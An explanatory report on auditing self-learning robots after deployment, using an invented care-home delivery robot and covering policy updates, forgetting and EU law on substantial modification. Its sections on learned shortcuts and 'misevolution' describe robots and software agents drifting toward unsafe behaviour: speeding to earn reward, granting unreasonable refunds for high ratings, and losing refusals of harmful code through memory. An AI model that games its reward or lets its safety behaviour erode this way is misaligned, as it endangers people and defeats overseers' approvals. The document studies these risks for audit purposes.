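# Auditing learning robots after deployment against the evidence from their design

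## What is a learning robot, and what does auditing it in service mean?

A learning robot gets at least some of its behaviour from data or practice, whereas older machines follow instructions written by a programmer. Regulators and buyers mostly judge robots before they start work, using the maker's tests and documents. Auditing a robot in service means examining it later, where it works, to check whether it still meets the requirements it met at the start. If the robot keeps learning, the result can change from one month to the next even if nobody modifies the machine.

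Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, sort robots into three generations. Robots from the 1950s to the 1970s repeated fixed motions without feedback from sensors. Between the 1970s and the 2000s, robots gained cameras and sensors for force and touch, and could react to their surroundings, but only by following if-then rules. Robots since the 2010s use AI to plan and to learn from experience. An auditor can read if-then rules, but learned behaviour is stored in a model's numerical parameters, often millions of them, and the usual way to find out what behaviour they produce is to run the robot and watch it.

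In an invented example, a care home has a delivery robot that carries meals and linen to its residents. The robot's approval requires it to travel no faster than 0.5 m/s within 1 m of a person and not to enter a bedroom without permission. Its designers also set out to protect the residents' dignity and privacy. In service, the robot learns shorter routes and better timings for its rounds. Similar robots are already in use. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) counts elder-care homes among the settings that AI-driven robots have reached. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a company preprint not yet peer reviewed, cites a claim by Diligent Robotics of more than 1.25 million autonomous hospital deliveries.

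### The policy and its training

The part of the robot that learns is its policy, the function that turns what the robot senses into what it does. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) write it as π(u | x) in their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, where x is the state, such as the robot's position and speed and the positions of people nearby, and u is an action, such as braking or turning left. For each state, the policy assigns a probability to every possible action or, if it is deterministic, picks one. It can be as small as a lookup table. A real robot never has the full state, so its policy works from sensor readings, information about the robot's own joints or wheels, and often an instruction about the task.

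Engineers train policies in two main ways. In imitation learning, people demonstrate the task and training adjusts the parameters until the policy closely reproduces what the experts did. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the care-home robot earns a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing otherwise, with γ = 0.99. A delivery that takes 100 steps is then worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.37, and one that takes 80 steps about 0.45. Training will favour the shorter route, and nothing in the sum registers a resident who had to step aside.

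Bharadhwaj (2021), in *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, gives the example of a robot that is rewarded for putting a cup of water in the right place but has no reason to avoid spilling water over the electronics on the table. Engineers can add a cost for such events and cap it, but the cap usually applies to the expected cost over many runs. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, stress that a cap on expected cost guarantees nothing about any single run. So even before a robot goes into service, the case that it will behave well depends heavily on what it did in tests.

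### Frozen robots and robots that change

A robot learns in service when its policy changes, so that the same sensor readings and the same task produce different behavior in June than they did in March. A robot can also react to something new without learning. If the delivery robot swerves around a wheelchair it has never encountered, it may still be running the policy it left the factory with.

A robot's behavior can also change while its model parameters stay the same. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) proposes a design that freezes the models for sensing, reasoning and action at deployment while a separate memory keeps growing in the field. An auditor who compared the frozen models with the factory copy would find them identical, yet the robot could act differently because of what it has stored. An audit therefore has to treat such a memory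 as part of the policy, and writing to it can be a policy update. A policy update is any change to the policy after the robot enters service, whether the maker ships it or the robot learns it on site.

How a robot may change in service is its learning mode. Eide and Holt distinguish four:

- Frozen: the policy stays as it was when the robot entered service.
- Gated updates: the policy changes only when the maker releases a new version that has passed its tests.
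- On-site learning: the robot changes its own policy from what happens where it works.
- Fleet learning: data from many robots change the policy of all of them.

The care-home robot learns on site. Fleet learning has also been put into practice. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a training run in which 96 robots practised for about seven hours in one day. The operators recorded whether each attempt had succeeded, watched over safety and reset the scene, but gave the robots no demonstrations or corrections. If the care home's robot belonged to such a fleet, its behaviour in the corridor could change because of something that happened in another building.

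Eide and Holt propose limiting how independently a robot may work according to its learning mode. On their scale from A0 (a person steers the robot remotely) to A5 (no supervision or limits), frozen robots and those with gated updates may go up to A4, on-site learners up to A3, and fleet learners only up to A2 unless each site controls its own updates. The ordering is sensible, but no trial supports the exact cut-offs, and the company that proposes them also has a certification scheme to promote.

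### The form of a compliance claim

Compliance means keeping to a rule or specification. A claim of compliance that anyone can check has four parts: the system, its operating conditions, the requirement it meets under those conditions, and the evidence that it does. Operating conditions are the places, people, tasks and limits for which the robot is approved; engineers call these the "operational design domain". For the care-home robot, one such claim might read as follows.

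| Part of the claim | Care-home robot (invented) |
|---|---|
| System | This robot, with its sensors, brakes and the policy of 1 March |
| Operating conditions | Corridors, dining room and day room of this home, 7 am to 9 pm |
| Requirement | No more than 0.5 m/s within 1 m of a person |
| Evidence | 1,000 test passes close to a person, none above the limit |

Even for a robot that never changes, the clean record supports only a modest claim. If the passes are independent and resemble those in the home, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the robot breaks the limit in fewer than about 0.3% of passes. At a true rate of 0.3%, a run of 1,000 passes without a breach would occur only about one time in twenty, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. With 200 passes a day, that rate would still mean about four breaches a week.

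Now suppose that by May the robot has learned that cutting through the day room saves forty seconds. The safety claim now applies to the robot running its May policy, but all 1,000 test passes used the March policy. The serial number, certificate and test report are unchanged. The robot may well be keeping to the limit, but the evidence on file no longer supports that conclusion. Gao and colleagues give the general rule that safety claims hold for specific policies, robot bodies and operating conditions, and that adaptation can invalidate them. They add that better task performance does not by itself establish safety, so the time saved is not evidence that the new route is safe.

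The update also changes the situations the robot encounters. In the tests it mostly passed people walking along a corridor, but in the day room it passes people in armchairs with their legs stretched out. The approval covers the day room, so the robot is still within its operating conditions, but it now spends its time in a part of them that the tests hardly covered. Some of the evidence still applies. How far the robot rolls after braking from a given speed depends on the brakes, the load and the floor, so that measurement remains valid on a new route as long as those stay the same.

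A frozen robot can still run into trouble if its surroundings change, for example if the home takes in more residents who use wheelchairs. Drift is a change over time in the robot's behaviour or its surroundings, relative to what the maker tested. The tested behaviour and conditions are the baseline. A sequel, *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), distinguishes whether a system was certified from whether it still complies with its certified baseline, and treats that baseline as a region with some width. A robot that passes residents at 0.42 m/s one week and 0.45 m/s the next has changed, but the change need not concern an auditor.

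### Testing, monitoring, conformity assessment and audit

People use these four words loosely, and it helps to keep them apart by who does the work and when.

Testing means running the robot, or its policy in simulation, under chosen conditions and comparing the result with a criterion fixed beforehand. The maker's engineers do most of it, sometimes with an outside laboratory. Conformity assessment is the legal procedure that shows a product meets its requirements before it goes on sale. It relies on test results. In the European Union, third-party evaluators called notified bodies can carry it out.

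Monitoring software, on the robot or on the maker's computers, records speeds, faults and near misses while the robot works, and raises an alarm when a reading leaves its permitted range. It covers only what someone has chosen to measure. Gao and colleagues note that a robot can pick up the wrong cup without setting off any alarm about the health of the system. The care-home robot's log would likewise show passing someone at 0.48 m/s as normal, even if the robot had startled them. Perlo and colleagues ask whether users, the government or a private body should monitor such robots after deployment, and find that European rules are vague on this.

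An audit examines the whole compliance claim. The auditor reviews the test reports, monitoring logs and design documents, adds checks where these fall short, and judges whether the evidence still shows that the system meets the requirement under its operating conditions. The auditor may come from a separate department of the maker, an outside firm or a public authority, but should not judge their own work. The word "audit" can also refer to a check before deployment, as in Bharadhwaj's early proposal, where human auditors judge a trained robot.

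Different parties hold the knowledge that an audit in service needs. In Eide and Holt's scheme, an AI laboratory or benchmark consortium evaluates the model, an independent accredited body evaluates the complete robot, and the site operator, with a named responsible person, authorises one robot for one kind of task at one site. In the example, that person might be the home's manager, who knows that residents now gather in the day room after lunch but probably cannot see that the robot's policy changed in May. The maker may be able to see that change but not know about the residents' new routine.

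### Legal encodings and value records

Design-stage evidence consists of the tests, proofs, formal-language rules and records of design decisions that the maker produces before the robot enters service. The rules and records at first seem more likely than tests to stay valid when the robot's policy changes, because they concern what the robot ought to do.

A legal encoding is a legal rule in a formal language that a computer can check or apply. If d is the distance to the nearest person in metres and v the robot's speed in metres per second, the speed limit becomes

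□ (d ≤ 1 → v ≤ 0.5)

where □ means "at every moment" and the arrow means "if … then". The bedroom rule takes the same form: at every moment, if the robot is in a bedroom, it has permission. Neither formula mentions the policy, so both remain correct statements of the rule after any number of updates. Software can also keep such rules out of the policy's reach. In the system that *CRAFT* (2026) describes, the rules of a site live in a separate store, and a proposal from a learned component cannot relax them. The difficulty lies in grounding, which means deciding from sensor data whether a fact named in the rule is true. Is the shape under the blanket a person? Did the resident's nod amount to permission? Gao and colleagues warn that exact verification of a formula does not guarantee that the system has grounded its terms correctly.

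In value-sensitive design, designers identify the people a product affects, work out what those people value, and turn those values into requirements. This method produces a value record, a set of documents that traces each value to a requirement and then to a test. For the care-home robot, the record might trace privacy to the bedroom rule, and that rule to a trial in which the robot stops at fifty closed doors. Dignity is harder to test. *ARC-2*, by Eide and Holt, describes a hypothetical pilot in which raters score how well a robot preserves a person's dignity while moving them to or from a wheelchair. The raters' agreement is 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.75), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Eide and Holt's framework requires a lower bound of at least 0.80, so it removes dignity from the certificate and requires a human to supervise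 that side of every transfer. The example illustrates how weak the evidence for a value can be even before the robot has learned anything new.

Even so, a value record can include information that the formulas leave out. Suppose the robot learns that the corridor past the bathrooms is the quickest way to the kitchen at seven in the morning, when residents are washing and some of the doors are open. It keeps to 0.5 m/s and enters no bedroom, so it satisfies both encoded rules. An auditor who knows from the record that the bedroom rule was meant to protect privacy has grounds to object to the new route, although none of the fifty trials at closed doors would have revealed the problem.

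## How do robots change after they have been tested?

The care-home robot found its route past the bathrooms by practising. Robots also change when the maker sends new software, when a carer corrects them, or when they store information about a place or a person. Some of these changes take months and others take a single delivery, and only some would show up in the robot's version number.

*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on human-shaped robots that keep improving after deployment. Researchers did much of this work on robot arms and four-legged machines, so it is also relevant to a delivery robot. The survey describes a robot by five components: its policy, perception, memory, workflow (how it divides a job into steps) and body as the software represents it, including calibration. All five stay fixed while the robot acts, and a slower loop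 updates them from experience over hours to months. For an audit, a change to any of the five can count as a policy update.

The survey sorts the mechanisms into four groups, in order of increasing autonomy. In self-learning, the robot gains new skills while trying to keep its old ones. In self-adaptation, it responds to a change it did not start, such as a worn joint or a new user. In self-optimisation, it improves something it already does, as when the care-home robot shortens its rounds. In self-generation, it produces its own practice tasks, training data or rewards. This is a sensible way to organise the research, but one technique can serve several of these purposes, and an auditor who knows the purpose still does not know which file changed or who released it. To find that out, it is better to start from what changes inside the robot.

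### Retraining and practice

In maker-issued retraining, engineers collect new data, train a new set of parameters, test the result and send it to the robot. Every parameter may change at once, including those that affect behaviour the engineers did not intend to change. Nguyen and colleagues cite a method that trains a humanoid's walking policy in simulation in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card, so for a small policy, testing and release probably limit how quickly the maker can issue an update.

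The training data can also come from the robot's own work, through reinforcement learning. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence trained two-armed robots to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. The robot attempts the task, and a person records whether each attempt succeeded. A second network then learns to predict how many time steps remain until success. Engineers retrain the policy on all the recorded actions, each marked as better or worse than expected, and then run it with the marker set to "better".

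The mark depends on a quantity called the advantage:

A = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + Vₜ₊ₙ − Vₜ

Here r is the reward at each step, n is the number of steps the calculation looks ahead (50 in the retraining rounds), and V is the total reward that the second network predicts from that moment on. Each step subtracts 1 from the total, a failed attempt subtracts a large penalty, and the counting stops when the robot succeeds. V is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left, and a positive A means the robot has progressed faster than the network predicted. An action is marked "better" if A exceeds a threshold set for the task.

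Amin and colleagues had four robots make 300 attempts at the easiest laundry task, T-shirts and shorts, in each of two rounds, without human corrections. The attempts in each round took at most 17 robot-hours if none ran past the 200-second limit. Throughput, the number of successes per hour, rose by 50% over the two rounds, and the success rate passed 90% after the first. For box assembly, each round consisted of 600 unaided attempts and 360 in which a person could step in. Throughput fell after the first round and reached twice its starting level after the second. On espresso and a harder laundry task, training on the robots' own data more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failures. The espresso robot also ran for 13 hours straight.

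The dip in the box results would matter more in a care home than in a trial. An update can make a robot worse, and residents would have to live with that version until the next update improved it.

Amin and colleagues evaluated the robots by throughput and success rate. In the espresso task, a spilled coffee counts as a failure, but an arm swinging too close to someone would not affect either measure. The trials are good evidence that deployment data can make a policy faster and more reliable at its task, but they don't show whether the policy still follows safety rules as well as it did before.

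### Corrections, adapters and memories

People can also teach a robot by taking over when it goes wrong. Nguyen and colleagues describe HIL-SERL, a system in which robot arms start from 20 to 30 demonstrations and then practise on real hardware while an operator steps in to correct them. The arms reached 100% success within 1 to 2.5 hours of training and worked 1.8 times as fast as arms trained on the same amount of human data by imitation alone. The operator stepped in less often over time, and by the end not at all. Without corrections, success was 49%, even with ten times as many demonstrations. These figures again measure success and speed but not safety.

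Learning this quickly is useful, but it makes the quality of the corrections important. Amin and colleagues mark every human correction as "better", whatever its calculated advantage, because they assume that experts always correct well. They acknowledge that even expert operators cannot guarantee consistent quality. In the care home, a carer who is late with lunch might take the controls and drive the robot briskly past a resident's chair, and the robot would then be trained on those few seconds as an example to follow.

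An adapter is a small trainable component that engineers attach to a frozen model. In one common form it adds a correction to the model's output:

u = u₀ + δ

where u₀ is the action from the frozen model and δ is the adapter's correction. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of ResFiT, which kept a base policy frozen and learned only such a correction, on a real humanoid that passed objects from one hand to the other. They see a trend towards small add-ons of this kind, which engineers can test, inspect and remove more easily than changes spread through a large model. That is a real advantage, but a small file can still make a large difference to behaviour. If the care-home robot's frozen policy chooses 0.48 m/s beside a resident and the adapter adds 0.05, the robot breaks the limit while the approved model remains intact.

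Some adapters change a robot's behaviour from moment to moment without further training. SplitAdapter, another system in the survey, estimates a load's weight and adjusts a frozen policy to suit. With 6 kg loads, heavier than those in its training, it completed 93.3% of full tasks, compared with 60% for an adapter that did not separate the load from other disturbances. These adjustments are not policy updates because the robot learns nothing new, but an auditor should still check that the tests covered such loads.

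A robot's skill library can grow while its model stays frozen, and so can its memory. LOTUS, which the survey also covers, cuts human demonstrations into segments and compares each with the skills already in its library. It uses close matches to refine existing skills and creates new skills from the other segments. A separate controller chooses among the skills at each step, so a new skill can change how the robot handles a familiar situation. A stored memory can change behavior even faster, since one event may be enough to create it.

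### Fleet learning and version numbers

Fleet learning can use any of these methods, and its main effect is to make robots change faster. In the 96-robot training run in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, seven hours of practice produced about 670 robot-hours of experience. A single robot practising seven hours a day would need more than three months to collect as much. With fleet learning, a change that the care home's manager might have noticed building up over a season could happen overnight.

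Whether an auditor can see that a robot has changed depends on both the learning method and how the maker organises updates. Amin and colleagues collected data in batches and retrained between batches, so each round produced a distinct policy they could number. They did this for convenience, and they say a promising next step is to update the policy continuously as data comes in. A robot updated this way could have a slightly different policy after every delivery.

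| Mechanism | What a check of the version number would show |
|---|---|
| Maker-issued retraining | A new number with each release |
| Reinforcement learning from deployment data | A new number after batch retraining; possibly nothing if the robot learns on site |
| Human corrections | A new number after batch retraining; possibly nothing if the robot learns on site |
| Adapter on a frozen model | The old number, unless the adapter has its own |
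| Stored memories and skills | The old number, unless the software saves dated copies |
| Fleet learning | A new number if all robots receive a common release, but no sign of where the data came from |

Nguyen and colleagues report that the field has no agreed way to audit such a change after it has happened. An auditor would need a record of what changed and how it affected the robot's behaviour, but a version number shows at most what changed.

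### Forgetting

A neural network may lose old behaviours when it learns new ones, because the same parameters serve many behaviours. Training adjusts those parameters to fit the new data, and does nothing to preserve an old behaviour that does not appear in that data. Researchers call the severe form of this loss catastrophic forgetting.

Suppose that when the care-home robot was approved, it could respond to the fire alarm by pulling over to the wall and stopping. Over four months of deliveries, it gains hundreds of hours of experience driving in corridors, but the alarm never sounds. After several updates based on this experience, it delivers meals faster but may keep driving during an evacuation. Robots are especially likely to lose rare safety behaviour this way because everyday work hardly ever requires it.

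Nguyen and colleagues propose a measure of forgetting that averages the loss over all the skills a robot once had:

φ = (1/K) Σ (best earlier score − present score)

where K is the number of skills. If the care-home robot has ten skills, nine hold steady and the alarm response falls from 1.0 to 0.4, then φ is only 0.06. The average looks harmless, so an auditor would want the score for each skill.

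Engineers can limit the loss. LEGION, which stores knowledge about each task separately, showed no average forgetting over ten manipulation tasks and had an average success rate of 84%. SkillsCrafter, which trains a separate adapter for each skill, lost 16.0% over 18 skills, against 20.8% for its strongest competitor, and succeeded in only 52% of attempts. Amin and colleagues took a simpler precaution. In each round they restarted from the original pre-trained model and used all the data collected so far, which they found helped keep the policy from drifting over successive rounds.

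A robot should forget some things, such as the calibration of a gripper it no longer has. It is hard to discard these without also losing its response to alarms. Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid system that explicitly protects a set of safety-critical skills from being lost in an update.

### Learned shortcuts

A robot can also stop following a rule because training rewards breaking it. With a reward of −1 per step, as in Physical Intelligence's trials, the care-home robot loses reward for every extra second it takes by slowing down for people. To pass one resident, the robot crosses about 2 m of floor where the 0.5 m/s limit applies, which takes 4 seconds at the limit and 2 seconds at 1 m/s.

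Suppose each step lasts one second, and the second network predicts that a delivery has 60 seconds to go as the robot nears a resident's chair. The robot happens to pass too fast. Ten seconds later the prediction is 48 seconds, so the advantage is −10 − 48 + 60 = +2. The meal arrives, someone records a success, and if the threshold is below 2, the fast pass goes into training as better than expected.

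Raising the threshold can strengthen this effect. For T-shirts and shorts, training on good demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy, so Amin and colleagues raised the threshold until only about 10% of the data counted as better than expected. This is a reasonable way to speed up laundry, but in a care home the same setting would select the fastest tenth of the robot's driving, some of which would be fast because the robot had not slowed down for anyone.

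The same study also has evidence that engineers can train a fault out. In a stricter version of the laundry task, the shirt had to end up with its collar centred and facing up, and the robot started from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. The method removes what people label as failure, so it could remove speeding too, provided that somebody or something checks for speeding as well as whether lunch arrived, and marks every delivery with a breach as failed.

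Forgetting and shortcuts can look alike in a log, because in both cases the robot no longer does what it did in the tests, but they need different fixes. The forgotten alarm response needs practice or protection during training. More practice under the same reward would make the speeding worse.

### Misevolution in software agents

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for cases in which a system's own improvement process leads it towards unwanted or harmful behaviour. They tested language models and software agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as writing code or answering customers), but no robots. Their experiments examine four ways such an agent can change: through its model, its memory, the tools it makes or finds, and its workflow.

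For the model route, the researchers compared systems before and after training on tasks or data the systems had produced themselves. Safety scores fell in all the models trained on self-generated data, even though that data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In two of the models, which were tested every ten steps over 200 training steps, the decline was gradual.

Memory made one coding agent much less likely to refuse requests for harmful code, without any change to the model's parameters. The agent worked through a set of programming problems for three rounds and stored summaries of the strategies it had used. Its refusal rate then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Instructing the agent to use the memories only as reference partly reversed the drop, raising refusals to 66.9%.

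In another test, Shao and colleagues followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then abruptly became unsafe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The researchers checked the agent with only ten test questions every ten rounds, in one scenario, so the study is better evidence that such an abrupt change can happen than of how often it does.

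The other two routes also led to unsafe results. Across eight language models, agents that made a tool for one task and reused it in another acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Automatic optimisation of a coding workflow cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow looked innocuous because it only combined several attempts at each answer, but the combining step tended to select the more detailed answer, which could also be more harmful.

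Applying these percentages to robots would be a mistake, because refusing to write malicious code is a different behaviour from slowing down near a person, and the language models date from 2025 or earlier. But robots have everything the memory mechanism needs. Suppose a resident praises the care-home robot for bringing her tray straight to her bed. If the robot stores that visit as a success and looks it up at the next door, it may enter another bedroom without permission.

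Nguyen and colleagues apply the four routes to humanoids and add a fifth, the body. If a robot's stored description of its own body is out of date, any check that relies on it, such as a simulation of a proposed update, will also be wrong. They argue by analogy and report no experiment on this, but they point to a kind of change that software agents do not have.

### Worn parts and changed buildings

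A robot's behaviour can change even when its policy, adapters and memories stay the same. According to the framework paper *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), changes in software, hardware, calibration, tools, communication, human behaviour or the scope of the task can alter both what a robot can do and the risk it poses.

An auditor who looks only for new software would miss changes to a robot's hardware or surroundings. Suppose a technician fits the care-home robot with replacement wheels that are 5% larger than its software is set for. The robot calculates its speed from how fast its wheels turn, so when its log shows 0.48 m/s, it is moving at 0.504 m/s, just over the limit. The policy has not changed and the log shows no breach. Or suppose the home replaces a carpet with polished vinyl, and the robot needs a longer distance to stop from the same speed.

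An auditor can tell the causes apart by feeding the same recorded sensor data to the 1 March policy and the current one, each with the memory it had at the time. If the two choose different actions, the policy has changed. If they choose the same actions but the robot now moves differently, the auditor should look at the wheels, the floor and the people. The comparison works only if the maker has kept a complete copy of the March version.

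On a robot that learns on site, the causes of change can also affect each other. As its wheels wear down, the robot may learn to command slightly higher speeds to compensate. When a technician fits new wheels of the correct size, the robot still commands the higher speeds and drives too fast. An auditor would need both the maintenance record and the record of policy updates to explain this. Nguyen and colleagues note that the adaptation systems they survey usually handle one kind of change at a time, whereas a robot in service may meet several at once.

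### Robots now on sale

It is unclear how many robots on the market learn in service. Nguyen and colleagues write that most humanoid systems remain frozen after deployment, but they are discussing research and do not count commercial products. Physical Intelligence's robots assembled boxes for real packaging in a factory, so the method has been used outside the laboratory, but this does not show that it is common in robots a care home could buy. Most robots probably still run frozen policies that change only when the maker releases an update, though this is an inference from the research literature. The studies of fleet learning show that it works on real robots, but not how many makers use it with customers' data.

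The buyer of any particular robot has to ask the maker about the robot's learning mode. The buyer should ask about adapters and stored memories by name, because a maker could truthfully describe the main model as frozen while either of them continues to change.

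## What does the law require when an approved robot changes?

Before selling a robot in the European Union, the maker has to show that the robot meets legal safety requirements. A later change to the robot requires a new conformity assessment only if it is a substantial modification. The EU's machinery law and its AI law define that term differently. Since an amendment in July 2026, the machinery law has been the main one for a robot like the care home's.

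### Robots that need an outside assessor

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, covers powered assemblies of linked parts, at least one of which moves. It does not mention robots, but Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, concludes that they will regularly meet this definition. The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The Machinery Directive of 2006 applies until then, so the examples here assume that the care-home robot goes on sale after that date. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), a summary from June 2023, gives the start date as 14 January, which the Union corrected a few days later.

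For most machines, the maker carries out the conformity assessment alone. A notified body must take part for six categories of product, two of which concern machine learning. One is safety components that carry out a safety function through "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The other is machines with such a system built in, for which the notified body assesses only that system. A safety function, such as stopping for someone in the way, protects people, and its failure could increase the risk to them. If the care-home robot's learned policy picks routes and speeds while a fixed controller handles every safety function, the maker may not need a notified body.

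A maker who does need one can have the notified body examine a specimen of the design, approve the maker's whole quality system, or check each machine individually. The quality-system procedure includes monitoring after approval. If the notified body finds that a machine no longer complies, it must require corrections and, where necessary, suspend or withdraw the approval. This monitoring makes the procedure the most useful of the three for a robot that learns on site, because a specimen's behaviour is weak evidence about a robot that has since been learning for months.

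### The meaning of "self-evolving"

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving", and it is unclear whether the term covers a model whose training ended before sale. Suppose the care-home robot stops when a neural network detects someone in its path, and the maker trained that network in the factory and then froze it. The network came from machine learning and performs a safety function, but its behaviour may or may not count as self-evolving.

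On a narrow reading, a frozen model does not have "self-evolving behaviour", so the maker can assess it without a notified body. The Regulation's safety requirements support this reading because they refer to the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life and to a "learning phase", phrases that make little sense for a frozen model. Mahler also takes "self-evolving" to mean self-learning, and gives the example of a robot that gets better at avoiding obstacles with experience.

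On a broad reading, behaviour is self-evolving if training produced it, even if the training has since stopped. The words "partially" and "using machine learning approaches" give this reading some support, and the purpose of the rule gives it more. Mahler quotes the legislators' justification for the stricter procedure, which was that data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity could considerably increase the probability and severity of harm. A frozen network depends on its training data as much as one that still learns, and it is just as opaque.

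The narrow reading is closer to the wording, although the broad one better fits the reasons behind it. The choice also matters for robots with gated updates, which are frozen between releases. On the narrow reading, a maker could argue that such a robot never evolves by itself, however often the maker releases new versions. Some frozen detectors would still face a stricter procedure, because the Regulation has a second list that includes protective devices for detecting people. The maker of a device on that list may assess it without an outside body only if the maker follows harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to meet the law) that cover all the relevant requirements.

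### Limits on learning

Annex III of the Regulation contains the safety requirements. Its rules on self-evolving behaviour apply to a machine's control system even when learning has no safety function, so they cover the care-home robot's delivery policy. The maker must design the control system so that the robot never acts beyond its defined task and movement space, and people can correct it at all times to keep it safe.

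Annex III also restricts learning directly. In the risk assessment, the maker sets the limits of the safety functions. The design must prevent the machine or its operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, including while the machine learns. On-site learning is therefore lawful only if the maker has designed the robot so that learning cannot make it hazardous. This is hard to meet because the maker cannot test in advance everything the robot might learn from months in a particular building. The maker could try to meet it with a speed limiter that the policy cannot alter.

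The limit on task and movement space is hard to apply. Mahler points out that users often decide what a robot does and where it goes, and that a software update or a new arm may call for a wider range of tasks. He expects technical standards to settle the details. The limit would also miss some of what the care-home robot has learned. The day room and the corridor past the bathrooms are inside its approved space, so neither new route breaks the rule.

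Before selling a robot, the maker must assess its risks, including hazards that the maker can foresee from the intended evolution of the robot's behaviour. A recital (an explanatory paragraph without binding force) in the adopted text of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) extends this to software updates that the maker already foresees. For the care-home robot, the assessment should have considered what happens if the robot learns to save time by passing closer to people.

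### Logs

The Machinery Regulation requires a robot's control system to support a log of interventions and of each version of its safety software uploaded after sale. This log must be available for five years after the upload. If the robot has self-evolving behaviour, it must also record data on how its software-based safety systems make decisions, and those data must remain available for one year.

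Both kinds of record serve only to show a national authority, on its reasoned request, that the robot conforms. These provisions do not give the care home, or an auditor it hires, a right to see the records, although Mahler notes that other laws might require disclosure, for instance after an accident.

The logs have gaps. If the delivery policy does not count as safety software, its versions need not appear in the five-year log. Another rule requires the machine to collect evidence of changes to its installed software or configuration, but does not specify whether a newly stored memory or a slightly adjusted parameter counts. An auditor also needs complete copies of the versions, not just a list, to replay old sensor data. Authorities can ask for source code where they need it to check compliance, but the Regulation defines source code as something that people can read and understand, and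 the parameters of a learned policy do not fit that definition.

### Substantial modification of a machine

Under the Machinery Regulation, a change is a substantial modification if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It is a physical or digital change to the machine after sale or first use.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
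4. It makes certain new protection necessary: either guards or protective devices that require a change to the existing safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Whoever carries out such a modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, including a new conformity assessment. The only exception is for private individuals who modify a machine for their own use. Ordinary repair and maintenance do not count as such a modification if they don't affect compliance.

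The second condition is ambiguous because the definition does not specify when the manufacturer must have planned the change. Read literally, it could exempt every update the manufacturer issues, since the manufacturer planned each one. The recital on updates foreseen at the time of sale suggests a stricter reading, in which a planned change is exempt only if the original risk assessment covered it. That reading makes more sense, because otherwise no change a manufacturer made to its own robot would count as a substantial modification.

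The fourth condition is about physical protection, such as guards and frames, so it fits learned behaviour poorly. If the care-home robot learns to pass armchairs at 0.8 m/s, the risk rises, but the obvious remedy is to restore an earlier policy, which requires no new guard or extra stability. Under the definition's wording, the robot could therefore become more dangerous without anyone having substantially modified it.

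The maker would still have to act. A manufacturer with reason to believe that a machine does not conform must correct, withdraw or recall it immediately. If learning led to a hazard, that is good evidence that the original design failed to prevent hazardous changes, so the maker would be answering for a design fault. National authorities can also order action against a machine that meets every requirement but still presents a risk. However, the law does not guarantee in these cases that the robot will be assessed again as it now behaves.

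### The AI Act's test

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets stricter rules for "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for example in law enforcement, or because it is a regulated product that needs third-party assessment, or a safety component of one. Three articles together govern what happens when a high-risk system changes.

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after a system is on the market or in service that the provider (the Act's word for the maker) did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the system was assessed. The high-risk requirements include risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

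Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment for a substantially modified system, even if it stays with the same user. For systems that continue to learn, it exempts pre-determined changes, which are those the provider settled at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) draws the same rule from a recital of the Act, under which a substantially changed system counts as a new system.

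Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to evaluate whether it still complies. Without this monitoring, a provider might not notice that the system's gradual learning had affected compliance. Under the three articles together, the provider must compare the working system with an assessed baseline, and the system needs a new assessment when an unplanned change is serious enough.

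| | Machinery Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Where the plan for a change must appear | Not stated; a recital points to the risk assessment before sale | The initial conformity assessment |
| Effect that counts | More risk, and a need for certain new protection | Effect on compliance with the high-risk requirements, or a new intended purpose |
| Fundamental rights such as privacy | Not explicitly protected | Among the interests the Act protects |
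| How long records must last | One year for safety decisions, five for versions of safety software | At least six months for logs of events |

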